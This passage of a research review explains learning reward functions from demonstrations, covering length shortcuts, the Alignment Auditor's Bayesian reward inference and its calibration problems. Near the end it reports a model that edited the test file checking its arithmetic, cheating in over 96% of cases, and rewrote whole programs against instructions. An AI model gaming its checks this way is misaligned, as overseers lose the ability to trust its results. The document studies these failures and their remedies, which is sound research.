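These are large gains from demonstrations alone, although GPT-5 rather than a person judged the poems. In Countdown, the untrained model was right only 2% of the time, so at first, telling the expert's answers from the model's was almost the same as telling correct answers from wrong ones. The critic could also check the arithmetic. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same accuracy as SFT.

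### A different answer is not always a worse one

For most prompts, a model's own answer may be good, so a classifier that separates expert answers from the model's has to use differences other than quality. Sun and van der Schaar define the reward as log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the demonstrator wrote the answer. For a perfect classifier, this equals the log of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability of writing that answer to the model's. If both are correct equally often, correctness on its own adds nothing to the reward. But if 30% of the demonstrator's answers and 3% of the model's open with a certain phrase, the phrase alone can add 2.3.

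Sun and van der Schaar expected this problem. To address it, they replace the demonstrations with answers from the model after SFT and use answers from the model before SFT as the negatives, so both sets come from nearly the same model. They tested this on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, with GPT-4's answers as demonstrations, by sampling several answers from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. This pairing gave the best results of the three ways of pairing the data.

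With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected answers beat ordinary SFT answers in 68% of harmlessness cases and 93% of helpfulness cases. Against answers selected by a reward model trained on preferences, they won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so a reward for its style could have produced part of this result. The remedy can't remove such a reward, because SFT also teaches the demonstrator's style.

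*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a length shortcut. Its reward uses only eight features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can read the weights much as she could read a reward written as code. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, some for adults and some for children.

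After SFT, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a fixed version of this reward. The model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The published weights on length explain this growth, since the added length alone would multiply the adult reward's odds that the expert wrote an answer by about 10. By the end of training, the reward ranked the model's answers above the expert's in more than 90% of comparisons.

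| Reward | Fixed | Refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The figures are win rates against the original model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and ties left out. SFT alone scored 79.0%, so the fixed reward with length made the model worse. Refitting the reward kept answers near 648 tokens because long answers soon became typical of the model instead of the expert. Leaving out length worked almost as well, but someone first had to suspect that length was a problem.

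The same experiments show that a reward can recognise an answer's author and still be little help in choosing a better answer. The classifiers separated GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's with an AUC (the probability that a random GPT-5.1 answer scores above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer) of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. Yet when Wiliński and colleagues used this reward to choose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, it beat a random one only 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children. They suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

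The same shortcut appears with human writing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Right in the Right Way*, 2026) trained a classifier to tell Reddit stories from a model's stories. The classifier relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Giving the classifier short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of the full text made training more stable.

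They also used human bug fixes as demonstrations. A model trained only to fool the classifier learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. The size of an edit is visible in every demonstration, but judging whether the fix works requires understanding the program.

### The Alignment Auditor: many rewards instead of one

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a similar comparison to audit a model that someone else trained. They use the model's behaviour to infer the reward it seems to optimise, then check whether that inferred reward can be trusted.

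The researchers created the behaviour themselves so that they would have a known answer to check the learned reward against. They took a baseline language model and used reinforcement learning to train a copy, the "expert", to avoid text that a toxicity classifier scores highly. Both models continued the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,000 text openings, for about 20 tokens. In each pair of continuations, the expert's is treated as the preferred one. The demonstrations therefore come from a trained model, not people.

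Bou and colleagues used seven models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, all small by 2026 standards. The inferred reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is the average of the model's internal representation over the continuation y. The two-option noisy-choice formula, with a fixed rationality coefficient, turns the difference between two continuations' rewards into the probability that the expert's continuation is chosen. Before seeing data, each weight in θ has a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule gives a posterior, a distribution over the reward functions that could explain the pairs. Its spread is meant to show how much non-identifiability remains. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

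| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The single-text results for toxicity are good evidence that the reward tracks the toxicity classifier. The pairs also contain other information. On high-risk prompts, the baselines produced toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time. If the pairs contained toxic text at a similar rate, a reward that ranked all the toxic cases correctly and guessed on the rest would be right at most 63% of the time. The accuracy above that must come from finer differences in toxicity or from other traits of the expert's writing.

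Bou and colleagues also describe the probabilities as well calibrated, but the published Brier score and error rate conflict. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Every wrongly ranked pair has an error of at least 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs ranked wrongly, the score must be at least 0.062, but the paper reports 0.053 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The two figures may come from different data or from rescaled probabilities.

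### Checking the uncertainty

The audit's second stage splits the pairs into five rounds and starts each round from the previous round's posterior. The posterior shrank every time, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a reduction in non-identifiability. They measure its size by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell to −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single-round fit. That total covers every weight, so if there are 2,048 weights, the width of this model's internal representation, the typical variance per weight is only about 29% lower than in the single-round fit.

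A narrower posterior can also hide the ambiguity that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose politeness and length always increase together by one unit in the expert's answers. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it. In a simplified version with 100 such observations, normal noise and starting variances of 1, the true variance of each weight is still about 0.50. The approximation treats the weights as independent and gives 0.01, which makes both weights seem almost exactly known.

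Bou and colleagues also measure how much the plausible rewards differ on a given text. If half of them give a continuation a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, the reward is uncertain. If all of them give 50%, the choice is close under every plausible reward. The average is 50% in both cases, so a single reward would not show the difference.

They tested this by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance of the reward distinguished the resulting continuations from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while an ordinary toxicity score achieved 0.55 to 0.58, close to guessing. The variance also correlated with a text's distance from the training data (0.989).

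That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the variance of the reward is itself a kind of distance from the training data. With independent weights, it is the sum over features of the squared feature times the variance of its weight, and each feature is measured from its training average. The variance is a sensible warning for unfamiliar text, but it would miss a shortcut that was present throughout the training data. If every expert answer had contained the keyword, its presence would not have triggered the warning.

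### Training a model on the inferred reward

In the third stage, Bou and colleagues trained the baseline again, using the average of the posterior as the reward. If the inferred reward is adequate, the new model should become less toxic about as fast as one trained on the toxicity classifier. Most of the original experts had reached a point where 2% or less of their continuations were toxic.

With the posterior from the second round or later, the reduction was comparable. The first-round posterior failed because the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was also worse. This test is stronger than accuracy on recorded pairs because low prediction error alone does not guarantee low regret.

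The later models wrote fluent text, but it was not necessarily relevant or true. One prompt sarcastically described a "social innovation" for getting back at men. After the second round, the model continued it by praising a charity that helps girls in India find jobs. The reward formula scores only the continuation, so it cannot directly penalise one that does not fit its prompt.

The audit therefore verifies that a weighted sum of the model's internal features predicts about three-quarters of the choices between expert and baseline, and that training a new model on that sum reproduces the expert's lower toxicity. This could help check a model whose developer will not disclose its reward. The toxicity experiment does not rule out other effects of the expert's training, since the new model might lack a change that the experiment did not measure.

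The audit also does not show what anybody meant by "toxic", because the researchers used the same classifier to create the expert and to validate the inferred reward. If the classifier wrongly penalised a dialect, the expert would learn to avoid that dialect, the inferred reward would penalise it, and the audit would count the match as a success. The helpfulness experiment has the same limitation because it used another reward model as the standard.

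### Asking the people who wrote the answers

An audit of intended meaning would start with answers that people wrote, then ask the writers to choose between new pairs of answers without seeing the reward model's scores. The pairs would separate the cues that the reward model is likely to have learned. One pair could contain a good answer and the same answer padded to twice its length. A reward for length would favour the padded answer. Another pair could contain a correct answer in the model's usual style and a wrong one in the writer's style. A reward for authorship would favour the wrong answer.

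Researchers could also test whether the audit finds a planted shortcut by asking all the writers to end with an offer of further help, without treating this as part of a good answer. This is harder to detect than an added keyword because the ending would appear throughout the demonstrations. Finally, the writers could do a blind comparison of answers from a model trained on the inferred reward and answers from the SFT model. Agreement would still apply only to the kinds of prompt they saw, and writers with different aims would need separate results, as different types of annotator do.

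### Demonstrations, comparisons and checkable answers

Demonstrations are practical because many organisations already have them, such as customer-service conversations or doctors' prescriptions. Sun and van der Schaar add that an organisation can use private records without showing them to outside annotators. They also argue that comparisons are noisy because annotators often have to choose between two similar answers from the same model. Their results suggest that a reward learned from demonstrations can do about as well as one learned from comparisons, at least when GPT-4 supplies the demonstrations and judges the answers.

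With comparisons, both answers can come from the same model, so the reward model cannot tell them apart by author, although annotators may still favour longer answers. The annotator has also seen the rejected answer and judged it worse, whereas a demonstrator never sees the answers that training will treat as worse. The standard process uses both demonstrations and comparisons. Zeng and colleagues report that new demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons, and that models trained by SFT alone do worse than those that also learn from preferences.

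When a program can check an answer, the result is much better evidence of correctness than resemblance to an expert's answer, but the check covers nothing besides correctness. Damani and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for passing tests tended to rewrite whole programs to fix one bug, even though the prompt told it not to. In another task, the model could edit the test file that checked its arithmetic. When they trained it on demonstrations first and then rewarded it for passing, it cheated in more than 96% of cases.

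Their solution multiplies the two signals. An answer that fails the check earns zero, and one that passes earns the classifier's estimate of how likely it is to have come from the demonstrations. Cheating fell to 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations in that task contained cheating. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed close in size to human ones. The reward for a passing answer still depends on how people happen to write, which may not be how they want the model to write. For example, a programmer who leaves out comments when she is in a hurry may want the model to include them.
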